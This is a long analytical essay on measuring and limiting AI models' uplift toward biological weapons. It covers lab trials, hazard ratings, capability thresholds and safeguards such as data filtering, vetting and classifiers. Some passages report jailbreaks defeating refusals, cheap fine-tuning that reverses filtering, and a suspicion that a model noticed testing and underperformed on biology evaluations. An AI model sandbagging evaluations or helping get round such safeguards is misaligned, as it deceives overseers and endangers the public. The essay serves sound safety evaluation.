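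How a question is asked also affects how much a model helps. Specialists write benchmark questions in precise technical language and include all the necessary information. A novice with a dish of cloudy liquid has to notice that something is wrong and describe it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* suggests that participants may have failed to get information the models could have provided. 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, though a picture of a failed experiment might have been the most useful thing to show. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, weren't more likely to succeed at the cell task, so more use alone doesn't seem to be enough.

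Mistakes also do more damage in the laboratory than on a benchmark. A wrong benchmark answer loses one mark and doesn't affect the next question, but a mistake in a long procedure can ruin everything that follows, as in the ten-step calculation earlier.

The laboratory trial is better evidence of what a novice could actually make, because a weapon has to be physically made. The computer-based study may be more useful for judging what models could contribute to someone who already has the practical skill, although it tested beginners. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with expert teams now. Such teams are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the task is to produce something new.

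### Where the novices went wrong

Nearly all the participants failed, although they had good models and a good laboratory. A novice can fail because she lacks practical skill or because she correctly follows bad advice, and the original results didn't separate these causes well. The low success rates were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed that practical skill is the main obstacle.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method at a computer before doing anything by hand. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original researchers had counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to succeed. That is a 21% success rate (12 of 56) for the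 practical part, which makes that part look very hard.

The requests did not reliably show what participants did, because many had asked for several things, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, 27 used the wrong materials in their final attempt, and four more had the right materials but the wrong method. The other 29 had an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part could be as high as 41%.

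If all 60 had started with a workable approach and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who got the approach right may also have been more careful in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway. Even with a workable approach, more than half of the 29 failed, so practical skill remained a serious obstacle.

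The reanalysis establishes that many participants went wrong before practical skill could make a difference. But these counts cover only the group with access to models, so they don't show that models gave uplift. They also cover only one of the three tasks in the core sequence, and participants who succeeded at it still had to produce a virus.

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared models from mid-2025 with models from 2026. They found that the older models made several consequential mistakes that the newer ones don't, and coped much less well with badly written questions. Both differences matter for novices, who write unclear questions and can't spot mistakes in the answers. They infer that a new trial could find greater uplift. That seems likely only if the better advice improves novices' laboratory work, and no known laboratory trial has tested novices with 2026 models.

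All such trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. Preparing this one took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Money is therefore less of an obstacle than the shortage of people who can run a trial well. METR proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, with knowledge tests for each new model in between. This would work only if a developer could still tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it would not work for models that anyone can download and keep.

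### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The argument about these results reflects an older one about how much laboratory work people can learn from words. If most of the knowledge required is tacit, a better chatbot will make little difference to a novice.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes perhaps the strongest case for the barrier in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on past weapons programmes. She argues that the necessary knowledge stays with the people and teams who develop it. States with money, documents and trained scientists still struggled when their specialists couldn't work closely together, and secrecy made this worse. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, made a related point about lab work when he told Hindustan Times that producing a virus takes more than starting with the right genetic material and hoping.

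In the RAND paper that challenges this barrier, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that people can put much more of this knowledge into words than the barrier's defenders suppose. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus and judged the models' guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

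Neither example fully supports that conclusion. The bomb-maker shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work, but explosives aren't living organisms, and case studies leave out people who tried something similar and gave up. The conversations with models are closer to a knowledge test than to a trial, since no novice had to act on the answers. The people asking were scientists, and in the laboratory trial newer models often gave beginners wrong advice, so accurate answers to an expert's questions may be a poor guide to what a novice would receive.

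In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make a more careful argument. They object to treating everything from pipetting to expert intuition as one barrier, and instead rank the skills by how long a beginner would need to learn them.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
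| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom are real barriers, but argue that the simplest route to harm needs only the basic ones, which many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. These figures show that basic skills are common, but not that someone can easily acquire them alone and in secret, since a degree takes years and students usually have teachers.

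They also distinguish kinds of tacit knowledge that a language model might affect differently. Some is judgement that experts could write down but usually don't, and a model might supply this fairly well. Some is manual skill, for which video may help more than text, as the participants' preference for YouTube suggests. The rest is spread across a team. A model might fill in for a missing colleague from another field, but it can't watch someone work and correct a bad habit they haven't noticed.

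The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. Growing cells was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet 55.3% of participants with only the internet managed it, far more than the researchers expected. That supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. About 94% of participants failed to complete the whole sequence, which supports those who argue that the barrier holds, although the reanalysis attributes some of these failures to bad advice. Participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory. By SecureBio's own estimates, that is enough to learn manual techniques but may be too little to learn to run a whole procedure reliably, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who keeps trying for a year.

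Much of the disagreement stems from different assumptions about what the attacker wants to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history is largely about programmes that tried to build dependable weapons, often in quantity. Jia and colleagues consider the least demanding thing that could do serious harm. If making it takes only basic skills, as they assume, the history of state programmes is less reassuring than it looks. That assumption needs evidence more than any other part of their argument, but nobody can responsibly test it in full.

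### Agents that operate biological tools

In these trials, people asked a chatbot for advice, but a model can also operate specialised software itself. Scientists use such software, for example, to design new proteins or to predict how a change to a protein would affect its function. Running it usually takes expertise, which keeps many novices from using it.

For RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* In the first part, the agents had web access and had to name a suitable tool. This part had 32 questions about what tools do and 29 about choosing one for a realistic design goal, each asked in both multiple-choice and open form. In the second part, the agents had to navigate the code of two tools and complete simple exercises with them.

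Many of the models scored around 80% on the questions about what tools do. All of them did worse on the realistic goals, partly because they refused more of those questions, but models that answered nearly everything also got more of them wrong. In the second part, the agents could often run the tools, but most couldn't do so consistently. Many of the failures came from mishandling data or from mistakes in working unsupervised. Lee and colleagues also varied the amount of biological detail in the instructions to imitate users with different levels of knowledge, but more detail didn't reliably help.

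This last result suggests that agents may not mainly help experts, since expert instructions didn't make a large difference. The agents often struggled with handling data and code, which may improve for all users as agents get better at ordinary computer work. But the study had no human participants, so it measured what agents could do, not how much they would help anyone. The researchers also didn't check whether any of the designs would work, and a real project would need many more steps, including laboratory tests.

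### Keeping the tests from becoming a hazard

A good test of dangerous knowledge contains some of that knowledge, or at least shows where to find it, so evaluators have to design a study that can succeed without helping an attacker.

The most common solution is to use a harmless stand-in. In the laboratory trial, participants learned skills relevant to making a dangerous virus by producing a harmless one, and the researchers split the work into separate tasks. An ethics board approved the plan. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security also advised on the design, considered the risks of publication and authorised it. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative in this group, so it wasn't wholly independent.

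Scale AI limited the hazard in the other study by keeping it digital, so participants handled no biological materials. The researchers kept the private benchmarks confidential and published combined results without operational detail. They recognised that reporting how much models help beginners could still attract people seeking that help, but decided that the need to warn governments and developers outweighed this risk.

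Evaluators also keep questions private to stop models and participants from learning the answers in advance. A few participants in the computer-based study found questions from two public benchmarks online, so the researchers stopped using one of them early. Lee and colleagues published the format of their tool-selection questions, with a blank where the biological task would go, but kept the questions private so they could reuse the test.

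Secrecy makes the results harder to check. Epoch AI complains that outsiders know very little about the quality of most AI companies' biological evaluations, because the companies often disclose so little about their methods and results. It accepts that companies may withhold some details to avoid dangerous disclosures, but doubts that this explains all of the secrecy. A developer can usually report how many people took part, what the control group had and how judges scored the work without revealing any dangerous questions. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a reassuring result is only the product of a weak test.

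Tests of how much a model helps become more dangerous as they become more realistic. A novice who grows harmless cells has made nothing dangerous. But if a team of experts used a model to design a new weapon and the design worked, the test itself would have created a hazard. Trials with experts will therefore need closer oversight and probably more artificial tasks, which would make the results harder to apply to real threats.

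## Rating the hazard and setting a threshold

A developer that has measured how much its model helps still has to decide whether that amount is acceptable. Engineers usually rate how bad the harm from a hazard would be and how likely it is, and agree in advance what they must do at each rating. For a capability hazard, the rating depends on how capable the system is, so it can go out of date as the system improves, even if nothing goes wrong.

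### OpenAI's ratings for Codex

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's analysis of Codex, its early code-writing model. The team tested what Codex could do before they assessed any risks, an order they conceded may seem counter-intuitive. Traditional risk assessment assumes that engineers already know roughly what a system can do and how it breaks down, as they do with a pump. Nobody knew this about Codex, so without the tests the team could only have guessed how likely it was to help with something dangerous.

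The team gave Codex increasingly demanding instructions. It handled relationships between two or three variables fairly well but did poorly with four or more. It never wrote correct code for processes that run at the same time and have to coordinate. It did best on problems that fit into one function or module, and it could not handle a specification for a whole system, such as an aircraft.

The team then rated each hazard by severity, from 1 for catastrophes to 4 for minor harm, and by probability, from A for frequent events to E for improbable ones. Risk analysts often multiply the two, but the team lacked the data to do that reliably, so it paired the number with the letter and looked up the decision for that pair.

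| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic, such as a death | Stop | Stop | Stop | Undesirable | Review |
| 2: critical, such as injuries that put several people in hospital | Stop | Stop | Undesirable | Undesirable | Review |
| 3: major, such as injuries to a few people | Stop | Undesirable | Undesirable | Review | Review |
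| 4: minor, with no long-term harm | Review | Review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

"Stop" means the risk is unacceptable and the company must stop operations and fix the problem immediately. "Undesirable" means senior managers must decide whether to accept the risk. "Review" means the risk is acceptable once managers have reviewed it, and "accept" means it is acceptable without review.

### The row about weapons

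One row of the published table covers malicious states or political groups using Codex to build aerospace or weapons systems more easily. This hazard is triggered when someone describes such a system in general terms and Codex successfully writes some of the code. It is a capability hazard because the harm begins with the model doing what the user asked.

Khlaaf and colleagues rated this hazard 1E, catastrophic because people could die and improbable because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. The low probability rating therefore depended on the model's limited abilities, not on any safeguard.

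If a better model raised the probability from improbable to remote, the rating would become 1D, which is undesirable. One more step, to occasional, would make it 1C, and the company would have to stop operations even though nothing had broken. The rating could also rise with no component changed, for example if users found a way to divide a weapons system into pieces small enough for Codex. Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that the risk wasn't high for the current version but might increase as the model advanced, and they called for continuous testing of its capabilities.

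Their reason for the E no longer applies to the best models. Anthropic claims in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new models helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. A company's claims about its own product deserve some caution, but leading models no longer handle only narrow tasks. Keeping the E would require another reason, such as effective safeguards or a shortage of people trying.

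The table also lists two controls for this row, which limit how many requests a user can make and how far Codex can generate nested or helper functions. These controls move the rating from 1E to 3E, but both ratings fall in the same band, so managers would have had to review the risk either way.

Lowering the severity of the weapons hazard, rather than its probability, is also odd. A limit on requests ought to make it harder to build a weapon, but it's hard to see how it would make a finished weapon less deadly. In the rows on biased code and buggy code, the controls reduce the probability, which moves both hazards from 2B ("stop") to 2C ("undesirable"). Perhaps the team lowered the severity of the weapons hazard because its probability was already at E, the lowest letter on the scale.

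A hazard rated 3E can become more likely and move to 3D while staying in the band for management review, but a hazard rated 1E would leave that band if it moved to 1D. If the severity should have stayed at 1, the company would therefore get its warning one step late. Khlaaf and colleagues offered the table as a simplified illustration, though, and called the effect of each control on the ratings an open question.

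The weapons hazard also had the mildest initial rating of the three in the table. A manager who dealt with the worst ratings first would have left it until last, which was sensible for the Codex of the time. But the grid doesn't show how quickly a rating could change. An analyst can add that by noting which new ability would invalidate each letter that depends on the model's incompetence.

### What the model adds

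States built weapons long before Codex, and a few people have tried to make biological ones without any AI. An analyst who wants to know what a model contributes needs its marginal risk, which is the risk with AI minus the risk without it. For deliberate attacks, a simple version is:

risk = attempts × chance of success × severity

marginal risk = risk with AI − risk without AI

Severity here means the harm from one successful attack. The numbers in the table are invented.

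| Input | Without AI | With AI | Who might be able to estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per decade | 2 | 3 | Police and intelligence services |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 2% | Researchers who run uplift trials, in part |
| Deaths per success | 10,000 | 10,000 | Specialists in public health and weapons |
| Expected successes per decade | 0.02 | 0.06 | |
| Expected deaths per decade | 200 | 600 | |

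Expected successes triple, and the marginal risk is 400 deaths per decade. The higher chance of success alone would have doubled the risk, and the extra attempt alone would have raised it by half. Even with AI, about 94% of decades would pass without a successful attack, so a long period without one would be poor evidence that the risk hadn't tripled. The change also might not show in a severity and probability grid, because a 2% chance and a 6% chance could easily get the same letter if each letter covered a tenfold range.

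Uplift trials help estimate only the chance that an attempted attack would succeed. Participants are volunteers doing harmless work, so a trial can't measure how many people would attempt an attack. That number could rise even if models gave no useful help, because people might try after hearing that models could help them. Anthropic acknowledged in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that governments know things about potential attackers' plans and intentions that companies don't.

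Severity could also change. A model that helped an expert design a more dangerous pathogen would increase the number of deaths per successful attack, and a trial in which novices try to reproduce something known would not detect this increase.

Even the input that trials inform remains uncertain. In the laboratory trial with novices, the interval for the factor by which models multiplied the success rate ran from 0.74 to 2.62. If the same factor applied to attacks, which is a large assumption, and attempts rose from two to three, the total risk with AI would be 1.1 to 3.9 times the risk without it.

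Measuring the total risk added by AI also requires a "without AI" baseline that excludes every model, including those already available. Suppose that five companies release models one after another, and each model raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points over the best one already available. The chance rises from 1% with no models to 2% with all five. Each company can truthfully report that its release increased the existing risk by a fifth or less, but together the releases doubled it. Comparing a new model with its competitors is still useful for estimating what one company's restraint would achieve.

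### From risk to capability thresholds

Developers probably tie their commitments to capability because they can test what their own models can do, and not how many people want to commit mass murder. A capability threshold is a level of measured or suspected ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Anthropic's earlier scaling policy, for example, paired each threshold with the safeguards required at that level.

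| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CBRN-3, used in 2025 | People with a basic background in science or engineering | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons |
| OpenAI's "High" for biology | Novices | Cause severe biological harm |
| Anthropic's CB-1, used in 2026 | People with a basic technical background | Make a known chemical or biological weapon |
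| Anthropic's CB-2, used in 2026 | People who lack rare expert talent | Develop a novel chemical or biological weapon |

This kind of threshold holds the other inputs fixed. If the number of attempts doubled, the risk from a model just below the threshold would also double, but the developer's rule would still require nothing new.

The thresholds also contain words such as "significantly" and "meaningfully", so two careful people could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model had crossed one. The policy has to settle who bears the burden of proof, because many results, including those of the laboratory trial with novices, are not good evidence either that a model gives people the kind of help described or that it doesn't. After that trial, a developer would have added safeguards if its rule was to act unless it could rule the danger out, but not if it required proof of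 danger first.

A developer that restricts a model only when tests prove it dangerous has less reason to improve weak tests, since they seldom prove anything. Requiring the developer to rule out danger gives it more reason to improve them, because it must restrict models that may be harmless until it has better evidence. This requirement also restricts honest users in the meantime, and the developer may never be able to rule out the danger if its tests can't imitate a real attack.

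### Acting without proof in 2025

Anthropic applied the second rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. It described the step as precautionary because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that its most advanced model would help people with a basic scientific background develop CBRN weapons, though it hadn't established that the model would.

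The evidence suggested danger but was not conclusive. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 clearly outperformed an earlier model on some proxy tasks. In a planning exercise, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the results. Anthropic reported that participants who had the new Claude models, without safeguards, scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than those with only the internet. The company had seen no evidence of uplift in a small laboratory trial the year before, with eight participants and an older model. Both groups in that trial did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a sign that practical skill might be less of an obstacle than people thought, but this inference is weak because the tasks were fairly basic.

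Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was similarly tentative in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the company's modelling suggested that someone "might" be able to use the model to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry. It soon did the same with a GPT-5 model. OpenAI defines the threshold as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the GPT-5 model could do this, but had chosen to be cautious.

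These precautions have since become routine. OpenAI treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry, and Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having reached CB-1. At least at these two companies, the first threshold no longer distinguishes much between new models, and the harder decisions now concern the next threshold.

### Known weapons and novel ones

By 2026, Anthropic had separated known weapons (CB-1) from new ones (CB-2). The scarce resource for making new weapons is the judgement of a few outstanding specialists. In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people who mean harm. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

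Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. These weaknesses limit how well it can replace scarce experts. Anthropic nevertheless applied the expanded biological safeguards it had used for its Fable models when it released Opus 5.5.

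The newest ratings date from November 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again decided that its model had not reached CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a system card review on his blog, thezvi. Teams used the model on harmless substitutes for weapons research, one of which involved viruses that infect only bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

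A model can therefore save experts a lot of time without replacing their judgement. Whether that crosses the CB-2 threshold depends on the threshold's wording, which Anthropic changed in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires that a model be able to functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and its *Risk Report* for August 2026 lists the updated threshold among the changes to its policy.

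There is a reasonable case for the change. Almost any good research tool helps experts, so a threshold based only on help could cover ordinary software. But the new wording looks harder to satisfy. A model that can "significantly uplift" well-resourced people seems much closer to meeting the old threshold than the new one. Mowshowitz complains in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* that the revised version counts only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts, and excludes other ways it could contribute. For instance, a model that let a competent team test ten times as many ideas might make a new weapon more likely without replacing anyone on the team.

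Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both models meet its High threshold for biology and chemistry, one step below the top rating, Critical. Previously, OpenAI said only that it was treating its models as High. OpenAI has also begun preparing for a model that crosses the Critical threshold by developing four scenarios for more detailed analysis. It has already faced the prospect of a Critical model in computer security, where it announced in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities and now says that both GPT-6.2 models meet that threshold.

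### Developers grade themselves

The company that sells the model usually also sets the threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the results. It can revise the threshold when a model comes close to it. Even an honest team, under pressure to release, can easily find a reason why an ambiguous result doesn't show that the model has crossed the threshold.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he objects that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have changed the decision. He says the company gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes". Anthropic's policy may have made this harder to avoid. Its 2026 rules put less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, as hugobowne notes in *Section 2*, a summary of another Anthropic system card. An overall assessment can include evidence that a threshold would ignore, but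 outsiders will find it harder to show that the assessment is wrong.

Self-assessment has sometimes produced results a company would rather not have published. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a news article on the company's August report, that Anthropic disclosed 133 million exchanges with contractors during which its bioweapon classifiers were off. Anthropic was candid in disclosing this, but the disclosure came after 11 months, and outsiders had depended on the company to find and report the problem.

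Outside review can help, as long as reviewers see more than the public does. METR reviewed the section on automating AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published two assessments, one of the text it first received and one that accounted for expected changes. It recommended that readers use the first, which shows what the reviewers thought before the company responded. Because the review covered only that section, it gives no assurance about the biology ratings.

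Using more evaluators doesn't guarantee that they will agree. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed little progress in biology, according to thezvi, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio found some improvements and some regressions, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. The evaluators may have measured different abilities.

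Mowshowitz suspects another cause. OpenAI reported that this model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and he thinks it may have done worse on the biology tests as a result. He makes clear that this is a guess, but it points to a weakness in any attempt to rule danger out. While a high score is evidence that a model can do something, a low score is evidence of its limits only if it was performing as well as it could.

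### Capability in law and guidance

Legislators have also included capability in their definitions of risk, though they mostly leave developers to set the thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to, for example, public health or security. The definition does not require a malfunction, so a model that gave correct help with a weapon could pose a systemic risk.

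Under the EU's AI Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Regulators can check that figure without testing the model for dangerous knowledge, but it measures the amount of computation, not what the model learned about biology. A small model trained on specialised data might fall below the threshold, although the European Commission can still apply the same duties to it by designating it. As adopted, the Act applied these duties from August 2025 and let the Commission enforce them from August 2026.

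Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. It names CBRN threats as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. It describes these threats as significantly lowering the barriers for malicious people or significantly increasing the impact those people could have. In the formula for marginal risk, lower barriers would raise the number of attempts and the chance of success, while greater impact would raise severity. Signatories must also define risk levels in terms of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 have this structure, though the company still decides what each level means.

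California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest AI models. The largest of these developers must publish how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars in damage. One of the listed routes is expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. A model that could help only with smaller attacks would fall outside the definition.

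SB 53 also sets a baseline by excluding information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A company therefore can't excuse its model's answer by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same one, as the five companies that each added a little could otherwise do.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance on misuse of foundation models. In the second draft, published in January 2025, NIST advises developers to identify who might misuse a model, and how, before they build it, and to measure the risk before they release it. It also encourages them to consider marginal risk.

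## Choosing controls and checking that they work

Adding a backup, improving accuracy and testing more are remedies for malfunctions, and none of them reduces a capability hazard. If the research assistant runs on two servers, someone who wants a weapon can still get an answer when one breaks down. A more accurate assistant gives them fewer wrong steps, as in the ten-step calculation earlier. More testing can show how much the model would help them, but it doesn't make the model less capable.

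The same remedies become useful once the company adds safeguards, because safeguards can malfunction. If two filters each miss one dangerous request in 100 and their errors are independent, together they miss one in 10,000. But filters trained on the same examples tend to miss the same requests, and then the second filter adds little.

Safety engineers generally prefer removing a hazard to guarding against it, since a guard can fail. A plant that stops using chlorine doesn't need a valve to contain it. For an AI research assistant, this means first trying to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, then limiting who can use it, blocking harmful requests, watching for misuse, and finally strengthening obstacles outside the model. Later controls can still be valuable, especially when the earlier ones are weak.

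### Removing the capability

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing documents from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion weights. They used a keyword search to find documents containing at least two terms from a list, then a small classifier to select which of these to remove. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search found, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

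The researchers also trained a model of the same design on unfiltered data, so they could attribute differences to the missing documents. On one type of question about biology related to weapons, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't reduce their general knowledge. The researchers first had to fix the public test, because always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. An analyst checking a developer's claim to have removed knowledge from a model should look for shortcuts like this, which can let the model score well without that knowledge.

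Unlearning methods are meant to suppress knowledge after training. They are cheaper because the developer doesn't have to train a new model, but they often seem to hide the knowledge rather than erase it. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing unlearning methods. Their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps.

That resistance looks stronger when measured in training steps than in dollars. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time. The estimate assumes that a suitable dataset is available, and some people would also lack the skill to do the work. A developer that claims its filter is durable should therefore state how much it would cost to undo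 and what data and expertise someone would need.

Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose, and compared models trained without viral proteins to unfiltered ones. One task was to predict how changes to a protein would affect it. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Filtering was therefore fairly selective and had more effect on larger models, though a single family of viruses accounted for most of the loss. Further training on the missing proteins restored the performance for about $80, even in the largest model.

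Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered well when given the relevant passage. They point out that a person who can find such a passage could read it without a model's help. This is less reassuring when the person is a novice, who may need the model's explanation more than the passage. A company that runs the model itself could use this weakness by giving only trusted scientists a database of the missing material.

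Without some arrangement like that, filtering denies honest specialists, such as a virologist working on a vaccine, the same knowledge it denies attackers. The evidence that filtering leaves a model's knowledge of ordinary biology intact comes from high-school and college-level questions. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of that test because it overlapped too much with the material they had removed, so their results show little about how much filtering hinders virologists.

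### Limiting who has it

A developer can also keep the capability and restrict who uses it. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two models Anthropic released in June 2026 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, which had the safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. By September the company had also set up an access programme for biology with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

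Vetting can tell a developer things that the text of a request often doesn't, such as who an applicant is, where she works and whether her laboratory has approved the project. The developer can't check her intentions in the same way. The people in the five cases Anthropic published in September 2026 were working scientists, and a researcher in a secret state programme might honestly believe that she was developing a vaccine. Vetting is probably most useful against novices and people with no plausible reason to ask.

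Vetting is hardest on honest people with few credentials, such as students, scientists at small companies, and researchers in countries where the developer offers no service. There seems to be little public evidence about how well any developer's vetting works. A developer could test its vetting by having people apply under false identities, and it could publish how many genuine applicants it turns away and how long the others wait.

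Most of the other controls work only if nobody steals the weights, because a thief could run the model on his own computers without the access check or the monitoring. The company can protect the weights by limiting which employees can copy them, and it can test that protection by hiring specialists to attempt a break-in. This doesn't hinder most outside researchers, but it does hinder those who want to study how the model works inside.

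### Blocking harmful requests

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add classifiers as a second check. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two generations of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of rules about what the model may help with, generates example conversations from the rules, and trains the classifier on them.

| | First generation, 2025 | Second generation, 2026 |
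|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Results of attacks by testers | 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers | One high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts |

The second generation uses less computing power because it works in two stages. A simple program examines the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't make the model refuse.

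The 86% is a sobering figure for trained refusal, the only protection left when the classifiers were off. But the attacks were meant to defeat it, so the model wouldn't necessarily have answered 86% of ordinary dangerous requests. The two results in the last row aren't directly comparable, because they measure different things.

The testing was also less thorough than the number of attempts suggests. Testers made nearly two attempts a minute over about 1,700 hours, so many were presumably small variations on each other. That is about ten months of full-time work for one person, and a state could easily spend more. Anthropic itself says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, and testers have circumvented both trained refusals and classifiers. Some of the attacks also made the model much worse at science, cutting its score on a graduate-level test from 74% to as low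 as 32%. The damage varied between attacks, so a developer can't rely on it for protection.

### A million biology requests

Even a very good classifier can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones when harmful requests are rare. In a hypothetical example, a company receives 1,000,000 requests about biology, of which ten are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

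| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9.9 | About 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | About 990,000 |

For each malicious request it catches, the classifier flags about 1,000 honest ones. If the company blocks every flagged request, it stops ten malicious requests and refuses about 10,000 honest ones. If an employee instead spends ten minutes reviewing each, the work takes about 1,700 hours, nearly all of it spent on honest requests.

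Catching the last 1% of malicious requests would hardly change this ratio, but reducing false flags would. At Anthropic's reported rate of 0.05%, there would be about 500 false flags, or 50 for each malicious request. But Anthropic measured that rate on general traffic, most of which presumably had nothing to do with biology, so the rate among biology questions is probably higher.

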